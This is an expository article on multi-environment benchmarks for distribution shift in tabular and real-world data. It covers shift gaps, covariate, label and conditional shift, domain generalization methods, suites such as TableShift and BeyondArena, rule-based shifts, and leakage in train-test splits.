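# Multi-environment benchmarks for distribution shift in tabular and real-world data

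## What a multi-environment benchmark measures

A multi-environment benchmark measures how well a prediction model works under conditions absent from its training data. Its builder takes data from several hospitals, regions, years or other sources, trains models on some of them and tests the models on the rest. Ordinary evaluation holds out a random share of all the rows. The test rows then come from the same places and periods as the training rows, so the score estimates performance only for those places and periods. Most early multi-environment benchmarks used images, and suites for tabular data, such as patient records, census returns and credit files, followed some years later.

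In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, for example, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which patients leaving intensive care in Dutch hospitals would return or die within seven days. They used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and trained it on patients from two teaching hospitals, OLVG in Amsterdam and Maasstad in Rotterdam. They then applied the model to a third, academic hospital, the Amsterdam University Medical Center. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. Guessing scores 50%. The model reached 72.9% on unseen patients from the two training hospitals and 71.1% at the new one. This loss of 1.8 points is similar to the variation between repeated splits of the data, which was a point or two. But a model trained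 on the academic hospital's own patients reached 76.5% there, and compared with that model the loss is 5.4 points, three times as large.

### Environments and the shift gap

An environment is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions, such as one hospital, region or year. Many papers call it a domain. Each row then consists of the inputs x (age, blood pressure, laboratory values), the outcome y and a label d for the environment. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, treat each environment as a probability distribution P_d over such rows, and treat training and test data as two mixtures of the same list of environments with different weights:

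P_train = Σ_d q_train(d) P_d

P_test = Σ_d q_test(d) P_d

The weights in each mixture add up to one. In the Dutch case, q_train is about 0.34 for Maasstad, 0.66 for OLVG and 0 for the academic hospital, while q_test is 1 for the academic hospital and 0 for the others. The training environments are those with a positive weight in q_train, and the test environments are those with a positive weight in q_test.

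If no test environment occurs in training, the task is domain generalization. If every test environment also occurs in training and only the proportions change, the task is usually called subpopulation shift and scored by performance in the worst environment instead of the average. Some tasks combine the two, such as a satellite-image task in WILDS that tests on later years but on the same world regions as in training.

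In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on unseen examples from the training environments. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on examples from environments held out of training. The shift gap is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy, so a positive gap is a drop in accuracy. Koh and colleagues report 93.2% ID and 70.3% OOD accuracy for spotting tumours in tissue slides from five hospitals, a gap of 22.9 points. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) subtract in the opposite order in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, so their gap of −34.49 points for predicting students' next answers in unfamiliar schools is a drop of 34.49 points.

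### Three kinds of shift

Two environments differ when their joint distributions p(x, y) differ. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out the two equivalent ways to factor a joint distribution, and the names of the shifts follow from the factors:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

Covariate shift is a change in p(x), the distribution of the inputs. A new hospital may admit older patients, but a patient with a given age and test results has the same risk as before. Label shift is a change in p(y), how common each outcome is. During an influenza wave, more patients have influenza, but the disease causes the same symptoms. Conditional shift, also called concept shift or Y|X-shift, is a change in p(y|x), how the outcome depends on the inputs. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) gives the example of hospitals with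 different diagnostic criteria for pneumonia, where two identical chest X-rays can receive different diagnoses.

The categories overlap because Bayes' rule ties the factors together. Suppose a test detects 80% of cases of a disease and gives a false alarm in 10% of healthy people. If 10% of patients have the disease, 47% of those who test positive are ill. If 20% have it, 67% are. The change in p(y), with p(x|y) fixed, raises p(y|x) for a positive test by 20 points. Strictly, "label shift" means that p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays fixed. Gardner and colleagues use the names more loosely, for any change in the corresponding factor, whatever else changes, and they observe that almost every real shift is an unknown mixture of all three.

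The Dutch hospitals fit that description. Their inputs differ because Maasstad performs no heart surgery, while heart-surgery patients make up about half of intensive care admissions in the other two hospitals. The outcome is also rarer in the academic hospital, at 5.9%, than in the other two, at 7.1% and 6.9%. The same kind of patient also seems to have a different risk in the academic hospital. The model trained on the two teaching hospitals predicted an average risk of 6.8% for the academic hospital's heart-surgery patients, but only 2.2% of them returned or died. For that hospital's other patients, it predicted 9.3%, and the true rate was 9.2%.

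The error worsened the imported model's ranking of patients. Its AUROC was within 1.4 points of the local model's for heart-surgery patients and within 1.6 points for the other patients, but 5.4 points lower for all patients together. Most of the loss therefore came from ranking heart-surgery patients too high relative to everyone else. Dam and colleagues suggest that surgical technique and local rules for admission and discharge explain the difference in risk. This is plausible, but their data cannot separate these causes from other unrecorded differences between the patients.

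Unrecorded variables are a general problem in tabular data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, point out that the prevalence of a disease may depend on lifestyle and income, which vary from place to place and are often missing from medical datasets. An image usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, so they expect conditional shift to be rarer in images. The type of shift affects what a benchmark can find. One good model may serve every environment under covariate shift, but under strong conditional shift the best predictions for the same x differ between environments, so improving a model in one environment may require making it worse in another.

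### Spurious correlations

A spurious correlation is a link between an input and the outcome that helps a model predict in the training environments but fails in others. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A hospital may have a standard set of tests that staff order when they suspect an infection. A model can then predict sepsis from whether staff ordered the tests, without using the underlying biology. It will do well until it is used at a hospital where staff order tests differently.

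The Dutch study contains a feature that could behave this way. In the academic hospital's own model, the most influential input was whether staff had measured creatine kinase-MB, a heart enzyme. It was no longer the most influential when the researchers removed heart-surgery patients, so it probably helped the model identify them. It is useful for that only where doctors order the test for the same kinds of patients.

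Flexible models may be more likely to learn patterns specific to one data source. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) transferred intensive care models for three outcomes between a university hospital in Dresden and a US database. Models of low and medium complexity kept significantly more of their performance than complex ones. The study used only two data sources, so its evidence about hospitals in general is suggestive.

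### Why the gap alone is a poor measure of robustness

A model with 85% ID accuracy and 78% OOD accuracy has a gap of 7 points, while one with 80% and 78% has a gap of 2 points. The first model is more accurate in the old environments and equally accurate in the new one, so these numbers give no reason to prefer the second, even though it is much more robust as measured by the gap. At the extreme, a model that flips a coin has a gap of zero. In TableShift, the training methods designed for robustness tended to shrink the gap by lowering ID accuracy, without raising OOD accuracy.

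The gap also mixes the effect of the move with the difficulty of the destination. Koh and colleagues illustrate this with software that finds wheat heads in photographs of fields. Dense wheat is harder to process, so accuracy will be lower in a densely planted region even for a model trained there. Let L be the score, in the new environment, of a model trained in that environment. Then

ID − OOD = (ID − L) + (L − OOD)

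The term ID − L reflects how much harder the new environment is, and L − OOD is what the model loses by being trained elsewhere. When the new environment is easier, the two terms have opposite signs and can cancel. This happened in the Dutch study, and also when Rockenschaub and colleagues trained a sepsis model on eICU, a collection of records from 208 US hospitals, and tested it on MIMIC-IV, another US database.

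| Model (AUROC, %) | ID | OOD | Shift gap (ID − OOD) | Local model (L) | Loss against local model (L − OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission or death, Dutch hospitals | 72.9 | 71.1 | 1.8 | 76.5 | 5.4 |
| Sepsis, eICU to MIMIC-IV | 74.9 | 76.9 | −2.0 | 82.4 | 5.5 |

The sepsis model scored higher in the new data than in its original environment, but still 5.5 points lower than a model trained on the new data. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend reporting the local score next to the external one wherever there are enough data. L depends on how many local examples the model had to learn from, so a fair comparison needs a local training set as large as the original one, which a held-out environment can rarely supply. Where they can, Koh and colleagues instead train on a mixture of old and new environments and test on the new ones. They did not have that control for the tissue slides,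 so part of the 22.9-point gap there could in principle come from a difference in difficulty between hospitals.

### Training methods that use environments

The standard way to train a model is empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the model f with the smallest average error over all n training rows, (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f(x_i), y_i), where the loss ℓ measures how wrong one prediction is. ERM pools the data and ignores environment labels. A domain generalization method uses those labels in an attempt to do well in environments nobody has seen yet. If R_d(f) is the average loss in training environment d, the main ideas are these:

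- Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the largest R_d(f), the loss in the worst training environment.
- Risk extrapolation (V-REx) minimizes the average loss plus a penalty on the variance of R_d(f) between environments, which favours models that do about equally well everywhere.
- Invariant risk minimization (IRM) learns a representation of the inputs, meaning a set of features computed from x, for which the same linear classifier is optimal in every training environment.
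- Feature alignment makes the learned features look alike across environments. CORAL matches their means and covariances. MMD matches their whole distributions, using a statistical distance called the maximum mean discrepancy. DANN trains a second network to guess the environment from the features, and trains the features to defeat it.

The objectives can rank the same two models differently. Suppose one model has error rates of 6%, 6% and 27% in three hospitals of equal size, and another has 14% in each. The first model is better under ERM because its average error is 13% instead of 14%. The second is better under Group DRO because its worst-case error is 14% instead of 27%. It is also better under V-REx if the variance penalty is large enough.

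With a single training environment, all these methods reduce to ERM. The worst environment is the only one, the variance between environments is zero, any optimal classifier is trivially the same across environments, and there is no second environment to align with the first. Gardner and colleagues could therefore run the domain generalization methods on only 10 of their 15 tasks. Some relatives of group DRO don't need multiple environments, because they guard against every distribution within a set distance of the training data and use no environment labels.

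Two training environments meet the formal requirement but may be too few. If both training hospitals share a habit, a method can't distinguish it from a stable medical relationship without data from a hospital that lacks the habit. Rockenschaub and colleagues had four data sources, which left three for training, and they give this small number as a possible reason why the specialized methods brought no consistent gain over ERM. Having many environments may also make such methods unnecessary. They suggest that almost any test hospital among the 208 in eICU closely resembles one in the training data, so simply pooling the data already works.

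*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) explains that training uses no data from the test environment, so even with many training environments, every method has to assume that something stays the same in the new one. Methods differ in what they assume. IRM and its relatives look for features f(x) whose relationship to y is the same in every environment. Slavutsky and Blei object that if diagnostic criteria differ between hospitals, the environment affects the label directly and in general no such features exist. They instead estimate how much environments vary, using a random offset for each one, and average over that variation when predicting for a new hospital. This aims to be right on average rather than in every environment, and it assumes that the new hospital comes from the same population of hospitals as the old ones.

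### The main suites

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed in 2020, with seven image datasets and nine training methods. WILDS, whose conference version appeared in 2021, covers ten datasets that include photographs, tissue slides, molecules, text and computer code. Two tabular suites, TableShift and WhyShift, followed in 2023. TableShift has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. For WhyShift, Liu and colleagues estimated how much of each performance loss comes from conditional shift. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a collection of 142 tabular datasets that includes tasks where a model must predict outcomes for a country or hospital missing from the training data.

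## Choosing datasets and defining the environments

A researcher building a multi-environment benchmark has to decide which deployment the test should imitate, which datasets to include, which variable to split the data by, how many environments to form and which to hold out. All these decisions affect the measured gap. TableShift is a good example because Gardner and colleagues describe the split and its purpose for each of their 15 tasks.

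### The deployment to imitate

The same table can need different test splits for different uses. *Beyond IID* describes two analysts with the same transaction records. Alice looks for fraud among past transactions for investigators to follow up, while Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens. Alice can hold out random rows, because the transactions she has to classify come from the same past period as the labeled ones. Bob needs a temporal split, in which every test row is later than every training row, because his model will only be used on new transactions. A random split would overstate his model's performance, since the model could learn from transactions that took place after the ones in the test, and a temporal split would understate the performance of Alice's.

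BeyondArena follows this rule for all its datasets, so the application determines whether the test rows are random, later in time or from unseen groups. A random split requires only that training and test rows are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would leave their joint distribution unchanged. The rows don't have to be independent, and Alice's are not if some customers appear many times. A grouped split puts all rows from a unit in either the training set or the test set, and suits applications where the model will be used on new units, such as a new country or hospital.

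Some datasets can test more than one kind of shift. For example, records from several hospitals over ten years could test prediction for a new hospital or for a later year. Each split measures only one of these changes, because splitting by year keeps the same hospitals in the training and test sets, and splitting by hospital keeps the same years.

Some TableShift tasks imitate moving a model to a new place, and others imitate training data that leave out part of the population. The ASSISTments task, which uses data from an online tutoring platform, tests on ten schools absent from training, as if new schools had joined the platform. The training data for Public Health Insurance contain only people without disabilities, because some disabilities make it harder to take part in surveys. The training data for Diabetes contain only white non-Hispanic people, because health studies have recruited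 too few others.

When the training data leave out a group, the gap for that group overstates the loss for the whole population. If the missing group makes up a share s of the people the model will serve, overall accuracy is

(1 − s) × ID + s × OOD = ID − s × gap

Disabled people make up about 15% of the rows in Public Health Insurance, and the gap is 14.5 points, so a model used on everyone in the data would lose about 2.2 points overall. The 14.5-point gap still matters because it affects only disabled people.

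### The variable that divides the data

Most benchmarks divide data by place or time, but any recorded variable can define the environments. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models pretrained on many tables, separates emergency from elective hospital admissions, people with graduate degrees from other credit customers, and forest above 3,000 metres from forest below. It also splits one dataset at September 2008, when Lehman Brothers' collapse abruptly changed the interest rates and confidence indicators in the data. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) divides its datasets by the age of the housing stock, US region, clinical cohort and continent, patient age, and employment sector.

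Splitting data by a category, such as hospital, produces a different kind of shift from splitting it at a threshold, such as an age limit. Two hospitals usually treat patients of overlapping ages, but a split at age 65 leaves no overlap, so the model has to extrapolate. A decision tree trained only on patients aged 65 or younger has no age split that separates a patient of 70 from one of 90.

The builder also has to decide whether the model may see the variable that divides the data into environments. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* removes it from the inputs so that the model can't read off which environment a row comes from. BeyondArena likewise drops the group column when each row has its own label. With that column, a model can memorize, for example, the average outcome of each training hospital, which doesn't help it predict outcomes at a new one.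 Even without the column, a model may still recognize a hospital from the tests its staff order.

Environments often record different variables, so benchmark designers must also decide how to handle missing inputs. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* drops any input that is unusable in either the training or the test data, and fills the remaining missing values with training medians. The paper acknowledges that the test cohorts' recording practices therefore help determine which inputs the model gets. This makes the test easier to run but milder than deployment in a new environment, where the model would have to cope with the missing column.

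The table below lists eight of the 15 TableShift tasks. XGBoost and LightGBM both combine many decision trees, and the tree gap is the gap of whichever tuned model did better on validation data. The last column gives the gap of a rule that always predicts the more common training outcome, which can be calculated from the shares of positive outcomes alone.

| Task | Dividing variable (held-out part) | Positive outcomes, ID / OOD (%) | Tree gap (points) | Gap of constant prediction (points) |
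|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments: next answer correct | School (ten schools) | 69.5 / 43.7 | 34.5 | 25.8 |
| HELOC: repayment of a home-equity credit line | Third-party risk estimate (one side of 63) | 25.5 / 56.9 | 22.6 | 31.4 |
| Public Health Insurance: person has coverage | Disability status (disabled people) | 22.4 / 63.6 | 14.5 | 41.2 |
| Sepsis: onset within six hours | Time in intensive care (over 47 hours) | 1.2 / 7.5 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
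| Hospital Readmission: diabetic patient returns | Admission source (emergency room) | 41.6 / 49.4 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| Childhood Lead: high level in blood | Family income (lowest level) | 2.9 / 8.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Voting: voted for president | Region (South) | 80.4 / 75.4 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| Income: $56,000 or more | Region (New England) | 32.1 / 39.8 | 1.3 | 7.7 |

Dividing a dataset by a variable closely related to the outcome produces label shift by construction. The risk estimate in HELOC is designed to predict whether a borrower will repay, so dividing applicants by it also sorts them by outcome. The share of positive outcomes is 25.5% on one side of the threshold and 56.9% on the other. Of the 12 models that Gardner and colleagues ran on this task, eight had an accuracy of 74.5% ID and 43.1% OOD, exactly what a model gets by predicting the negative outcome for everyone. Their gap of 31.4 points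 is therefore the change in the base rate. In Childhood Lead, all the models matched the constant prediction to within a tenth of a point, so the gap there comes from the rise in the share of high lead levels from 2.9% to 8.0%.

The HELOC split is still realistic, because a lender learns about repayment only from the applicants it accepts, and often accepts them based on such a score. But the gap on a task like this shows little about whether a model learned relationships that hold in both groups. Publishing each environment's outcome rate lets readers make the comparison in the last column themselves.

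### How many environments result

By Gardner and colleagues' count, 10 of the 15 tasks have more than one training environment. The other five divide the data in two, for example into people with and without disabilities, which leaves one environment for training. Even among the ten, the number varies widely. *LimiX* (2025), which introduced a pretrained model for tables, lists the following numbers of training environments for TableShift tasks:

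- ASSISTments: 386 schools
- College Scorecard, which predicts whether a college has a low completion rate: 26 types of institution
- Hospital Readmission: 15 admission sources
- Income and Food Stamps: 9 regions each
- Voting: 4 regions
- Diabetes and Public Health Insurance: 1 group each

These counts don't always agree with the original ones. Gardner and colleagues give about 700 training schools for ASSISTments and 20 admission sources for Hospital Readmission. They mark Diabetes as having several training environments, although they describe white non-Hispanic people as the only training group. For Sepsis, by contrast, they treat the training data as one environment, while *LimiX* lists 47, apparently one for each hour in intensive care, even though both papers report the same number of training rows. When a threshold on a variable defines the split, a builder can count two environments,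 one on each side, or dozens, one for each value of the variable.

The number of environments changes what a method does. Group DRO reduces to ordinary training with one Sepsis environment, but with 47 it concentrates on the hour with the largest loss. A benchmark therefore needs to publish the split and an environment label for every row. It also needs fixed data versions. *LimiX* lists 34,796 training rows for Voting, while Gardner and colleagues list 4,159, so the two papers' Voting results come from different data.

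More environments are not always better. Gardner and colleagues found it impractical to run the domain generalization methods with hundreds of schools, so they left out ASSISTments and reported results for those methods on nine tasks. Very fine divisions also leave few rows in each environment. The ten held-out schools in ASSISTments contribute 2,118 answers, about 212 each, while the training schools average several thousand. The largest gap in the suite thus comes from ten schools that have unusually little data and may differ from typical schools in other ways.

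The number of held-out environments limits the claims a result can support. Income has 75,911 test rows, all from New England. They give a precise estimate of the loss there, with a standard error of 0.2 points, but no information about how much the loss varies across regions. For a claim about new schools in general, the sample size in ASSISTments is closer to 10, the number of held-out schools, than to 1,906, the number of test rows.

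### Which environments to hold out

Gardner and colleagues began with splits that matched a real situation and seemed likely to lower performance. They kept a split if the performance of tuned tree models fell by at least one point. When no split was obvious, they picked a plausible variable from the literature, held out each of its values in turn and kept the value that produced the largest gap. They repeated this until they found a realistic split that lowered performance.

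The Sepsis data come from two hospitals, and the natural test is to train on one and test on the other. Gardner and colleagues tried this and found no performance gap for tuned tree models, so they split the data by time in intensive care instead. The published task therefore leaves out the cross-hospital result, which many hospitals would want to know.

The held-out domain for Hospital Readmission, emergency room admissions, was chosen after various admission sources were tried. These admissions account for 57% of all rows, so the model is trained on the other sources and tested on the most common one. Income and Food Stamps use the same census regions, but Income holds out New England and Food Stamps holds out a group of southern states. A difference between their performance gaps could therefore come from the outcome being predicted or from the region.

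A benchmark that holds out the region with the largest performance gap tests an unfavourable case. Suppose the true gaps of ten regions follow a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 2 points. The largest gap will then be about 5 points on average, while a user who takes the model to a typical new region should expect a loss of 2 points. Small test sets make the problem worse because the largest measured gap is then partly luck. A builder can avoid this by choosing the held-out region before training any model, or by holding out every region in turn and reporting all the gaps.

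### Which datasets to admit

TableShift admits a dataset if it meets six criteria:

- It is publicly available, with documentation of its source and variables.
- It contains real data, with nothing simulated.
- It has at least three inputs and 1,000 rows.
- Its inputs are of mixed types, such as numbers and categories.
- It supports a meaningful yes-or-no prediction.
- Well-tuned tree models show a statistically significant gap on it.

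TableShift can't show how common gaps are, because the last criterion excluded datasets on which the trees lost nothing. The median gap of 5.1 points among its 15 tasks is therefore little evidence about tabular data in general. The suite can still show how models compare where a loss exists.

The tasks don't all meet the criterion equally well. The reported Voting gap of 2.6 points, which is for LightGBM, has a standard error of 1.6, so it is not significant at the 5% level. XGBoost lost 4.7 points on the same task, which would be significant.

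Selecting tasks by accuracy gap also favours one kind of label shift. In all 15 tasks, the majority outcome in training is less common in the held-out environment than in training. This shift lowers accuracy even for a model that always predicts that outcome, while the opposite shift would raise that model's accuracy and tend to hide a loss. Selection is probably only part of the explanation, since several tasks deliberately hold out people at higher risk, such as poor children in Childhood Lead.

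Selecting splits by model performance can also bias comparisons between models. If a builder picks splits on which XGBoost and LightGBM do badly, some of those splits will be particularly hard for these two models, and other models will look better by comparison. Gardner and colleagues still found no model that consistently beat the tree models. This bias cannot explain that result because, if anything, it favored the other models.

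BeyondArena selects datasets that represent real prediction problems. Its curators kept 142 of the 1,128 datasets they collected from public repositories and 21 earlier benchmark studies, including TableShift. They rejected most of the others for being duplicates, not representing a real application or not originally coming from a prediction task. A dataset also needed at least 100 training rows and had to be free of obvious ethical problems. Some of these criteria call for judgement. At least one of four curators reviewed each selected dataset, and two or more reviewed 51% of them.

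BeyondArena avoids the selection effect in TableShift because it doesn't require a gap between ID and OOD performance. But its main results rank models against each other on the test data, so they don't show how common gaps are either. Estimating this would require ID and OOD scores for a sample of datasets and splits chosen without regard to the gap.

### Environments in other suites

WILDS takes its environments from each application, such as the hospital for tissue slides, the camera for wildlife photographs, the author for product reviews, the repository for computer code and the scaffold, or core structure, for molecules. This range makes it hard to compare performance gaps across its datasets, but each split corresponds to a shift that occurs in real use.

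Wild-Time, from 2022, splits all its datasets by time. They include yearbook portraits, satellite images, news headlines and patient records. TabReD, from 2024, does the same for tables from industry, and *Beyond IID* credits it with identifying the lack of temporal data in tabular deep learning benchmarks. The builder has less freedom when splitting by time than by place, because the held-out environment has to be the latest one. But the builder still chooses the date of the split, and splitting at September 2008 gives a very different test from splitting in a quiet year.

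The second version of Shifts contains five tasks. Two use tabular data, to predict the weather and the power consumption of cargo ships. The others involve translation, vehicle motion and brain scans. Gardner and colleagues considered two tabular tasks too few for a reliable benchmark. They noted that these two don't cover fields such as medicine and finance, and that no task in Shifts includes attributes such as race and gender. Wild-Tab, from 2023, also concentrates on weather and power consumption, and all its tasks are regression tasks.

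### Shifts made by rule

Natural environments give a builder little control over the shift. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* describes the drawback of its realistic splits as having one shift per dataset instead of a family of shifts that the researcher can adjust. A builder can create such a family by writing a rule that selects or divides rows in existing data.

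Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026), in *INCONVENIENT*, use such a rule to imitate convenience samples, meaning data from whichever people were easiest to reach. They start from 200 tabular datasets and generate about 15,500 biased training sets. The test set is always a random half of the original data. For each biased training set, the procedure is as follows:

1. Fit a linear or logistic regression to the whole training half, to obtain a reference coefficient for each input.
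2. Choose one or more target inputs and a change to their coefficients. The change can multiply a coefficient by 1.15 to 5, shrink it to between 0.2 and 0.9 of its size, or reverse its sign.
3. Score each training row by how strongly it would push the coefficients in the desired direction.
4. Start with the highest-scoring rows, refit the regression and check the coefficients. If they have not changed enough, add the next batch of rows and repeat.
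5. Discard the attempt if the rows run out before the coefficients reach the target.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the score of row i is

s_i = Σ_j (y_i − p_i) x_ij w_j

where the sum runs over the target inputs, p_i is the probability that the reference model predicts and w_j sets the direction. To reverse a positive coefficient, w_j is −1. Suppose the risk of a disease rises with age, and let x be age measured from the average in standard deviations. An older patient (x = 1) with a predicted risk of 0.8 who stayed healthy (y = 0) scores (0 − 0.8) × 1 × (−1) = 0.8. A younger patient (x = −1) with a predicted risk of 0.2 who fell ill (y = 1) also scores 0.8. The rule therefore collects healthy older patients and ill younger ones, until age appears to protect against the disease.

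The performance measure is the score of a model trained on representative data minus the score of one trained on the biased sample, with both tested on the same rows. This corresponds to the loss against a local model, L − OOD, so a harder or easier test population can't distort it. But the biased sample is usually smaller than the full training half, so part of the loss may come from having fewer rows. Comparing against a model trained on a random sample of the same size would separate the effect of bias from the effect of sample size.

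The rule controls the regression coefficients more tightly than it controls the type of shift. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues point out that selecting rows this way changes p(x), p(y) and p(y|x) together. They also explain why the task is hard for an ordinary model. A researcher can correct for selection that depends only on the inputs by reweighting the rows, but if selection depends on the outcome, the biased sample alone doesn't contain enough information to recover the true relationship. The benchmark is for methods that draw on outside knowledge, such as a language model that already associates age with disease, so it uses only datasets with meaningful input names.

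INCONVENIENT also selects training sets by performance gap, dropping every biased set that lowers AUROC by less than 0.1. For numerical outcomes, it applies the same threshold to R², the share of variance that the model explains. It also drops stronger shifts that lower performance no more than weaker ones already included. The large losses in the benchmark are therefore not evidence that convenience samples usually lower performance this much.

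*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) gives a general form for rules that divide data. A characterization function c turns each example s into a description e = c(s), and a splitting function f assigns that description to the seen or unseen part. The Sepsis split in TableShift fits this form, with c giving the hours a patient has spent in intensive care and f putting everything above 47 hours in the unseen part. A benchmark builder can change the variable and still withhold its extreme values, or keep the variable and change how the split withholds values.

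Navarro and colleagues apply this to about 45,000 traffic scenes from Waymo, in which a model has to predict how vehicles and other road users will move. They divide the same scenes in three ways:

- **Irrelevant road users:** c counts the road users that don't affect the main vehicle, and f holds out the 15% of scenes with the highest counts.
- **Safety:** c scores how much danger the main vehicle has to anticipate, and f again holds out the top 15%.
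- **Road layout:** c describes the road map as a network, and f groups similar maps and holds out the most distinct groups.

They also include a random split as a control. With it, the average error in a road user's predicted final position was 0.6% higher on the test scenes than on the validation scenes. With the three rules, it was 11% to 21% higher. This control is easy to add and shows how much difference would arise without a deliberate shift.

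Even here, the rule does not always isolate one change. Navarro and colleagues also delete the irrelevant road users from the held-out scenes of the first split but leave the training scenes intact, so the rise in error reflects both the crowding and the deletions. In the split by road layout, the held-out scenes are mostly simple straight roads. Position errors rose there, but predicted collisions fell by 5%, so whether the new environment is harder depends on the measure.

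Control is useful mainly because a researcher can vary the severity of one shift and see where a model starts to fail, which isn't possible with a single pair of hospitals. Rules also let researchers apply several shifts to the same data, so differences between datasets don't confound comparisons between shifts.

Rule-based shifts are less realistic because a rule changes only what its writer thought of, whereas a real move to another hospital changes the patients, the equipment, the coding of diagnoses and the set of recorded variables all at once. The frequency of each shift is also arbitrary. INCONVENIENT contains about 78 biased training sets per dataset, and the proportion of each kind depends on its list of multipliers and its filters rather than on how often such samples occur. An average over all 15,500 training sets therefore doesn't estimate the loss a practitioner should expect.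 The training sets also aren't independent tests, because they come from only 200 datasets.

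## Splitting the data for testing and tuning

Once the environments are fixed, the builder must split the data twice. The outer split separates the training data from the test data, and the benchmark reports the score on the test data. The inner split divides the training data into rows for fitting the model and validation rows for choosing its settings, such as the depth of a decision tree.

### Why there are two splits

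A score used to choose a model overestimates how well that model will perform. BeyondArena tries 25 settings for each model it tunes. Suppose all 25 are equally good and each validation score has an independent random error of about 1 point. The highest validation score will then be about 2 points above that setting's true accuracy, and a longer search would widen the gap. Scores on the outer test data don't have this bias because those data aren't used to choose the setting. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of 2,047 datasets, cites a 2006 result that an unbiased estimate after model selection requires nested cross-validation. Ordinary cross-validation splits the data into several folds and holds out each in turn. Nested cross-validation also repeats the whole search within each outer training set.

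Test data also lose their value if researchers keep looking at them. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) calls this test-set erosion and warns that it may be happening when test scores rise between versions of an analysis without a matching gain on independent data. It advises researchers to lock the test set, commit to decisions in advance and obtain fresh test data after any reuse. A public benchmark can't fully follow this advice, because everyone who develops a model can see its test scores.

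*Beyond IID* describes a full procedure. For random and grouped tasks, BeyondArena uses three outer folds and repeats the division up to 20 times on the smallest datasets, which gives up to 60 outer splits. For temporal tasks, the curators choose a prediction horizon that suits the application, then move the dividing date back step by step to create several splits. Each training set usually has eight inner folds, which follow the same rule as the outer split, so they keep groups together in grouped tasks and use blocks of time in temporal ones.

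### A patient on both sides of the split

Leakage occurs when model development uses information that would be unavailable for the real prediction. Suppose a dataset has 100 patients with ten rows each. Half have a chronic disease, and each patient's label is the same in all ten rows. If a random split puts 80% of the rows in the training set, a typical patient has eight rows there and two in the test set. The chance that all ten of a patient's rows are in the same set is only about 11%, and the chance that a given test row has no other row from the same patient in the training set is less than one in a million.

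A model can exploit this by recognizing patients from their height, year of birth and blood group and returning their training labels. It could score close to 100% on the test rows without learning anything about the disease, but it would do no better than chance on new patients.

A grouped split puts all 800 rows from 80 patients in the training set and the other 20 patients in the test set. The same model now scores about 50%, which is the right estimate for a hospital that wants to diagnose new patients. As with the ten held-out schools in ASSISTments, the effective sample size is closer to the 20 test patients than to their 200 rows. If a model tends to be right or wrong about all of a patient's rows together, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 9 points, rather than the 3 points for 200 independent rows. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) makes this point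 about identifying drones from radio recordings cut into segments, where the number of independent recordings governs both the bias and the variance of the estimate.

Researchers can check for this kind of leakage by scoring a model under both splits. According to *Model validation in machine learning*, a row-level score far above the patient-level score is a warning sign, as is being able to predict the patient's identifier from the inputs.

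Not every use calls for a grouped split. A hospital that only monitors patients it already knows can use their earlier rows but not their later ones, so it would need to split each patient's history by time.

Leakage can also happen before the split. If test rows contribute to the averages used to fill in missing values or rescale the inputs, they influence the model even if they are later held out. In a multi-environment benchmark, such averages would give the model information about the patients in the held-out hospital. Every preprocessing step that learns from data, including feature selection, therefore has to use the training rows alone. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* recounts a 2002 finding that selecting features on the full dataset before cross-validation severely biased the error estimates in gene expression studies.

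These mistakes are common in published benchmarks. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets from earlier tabular benchmarks and found leaks in 11 of them, caused by errors in data preparation, near-duplicate rows and unsuitable splits. They also found 53 datasets that may drift over time, but only 15 of these have the timestamps needed for a temporal split. Splitting the rest by time would require going back to the original source.

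### How much random test splits change a ranking

Leakage would do little harm to a comparison of models if it raised every score by the same amount. To see whether it does, researchers compare the ranking under one split with the ranking under another, often using Kendall's tau. This measure looks at every pair of models. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in the opposite order, then for n models without ties

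τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The share of pairs that change order is (1 − τ)/2, so a τ of 0.60 means that 20% of the pairs switched.

*Beyond IID* replaced the grouped outer split with a random one on two datasets and ran six models on each. The task in *musk* is to predict whether a molecule is a musk, and the task in *sat11_hand_algo_runtime* is to predict how long an algorithm will run. Tau between the grouped and random rankings was 0.60 for *musk* and 0.49 for the runtime data, so about a fifth of the model pairs changed order on *musk* and about a quarter on the runtime data. The random split made *musk* so easy that almost every model had an error of zero, so their order there means very little. It also made the runtime task much easier, though not trivial.

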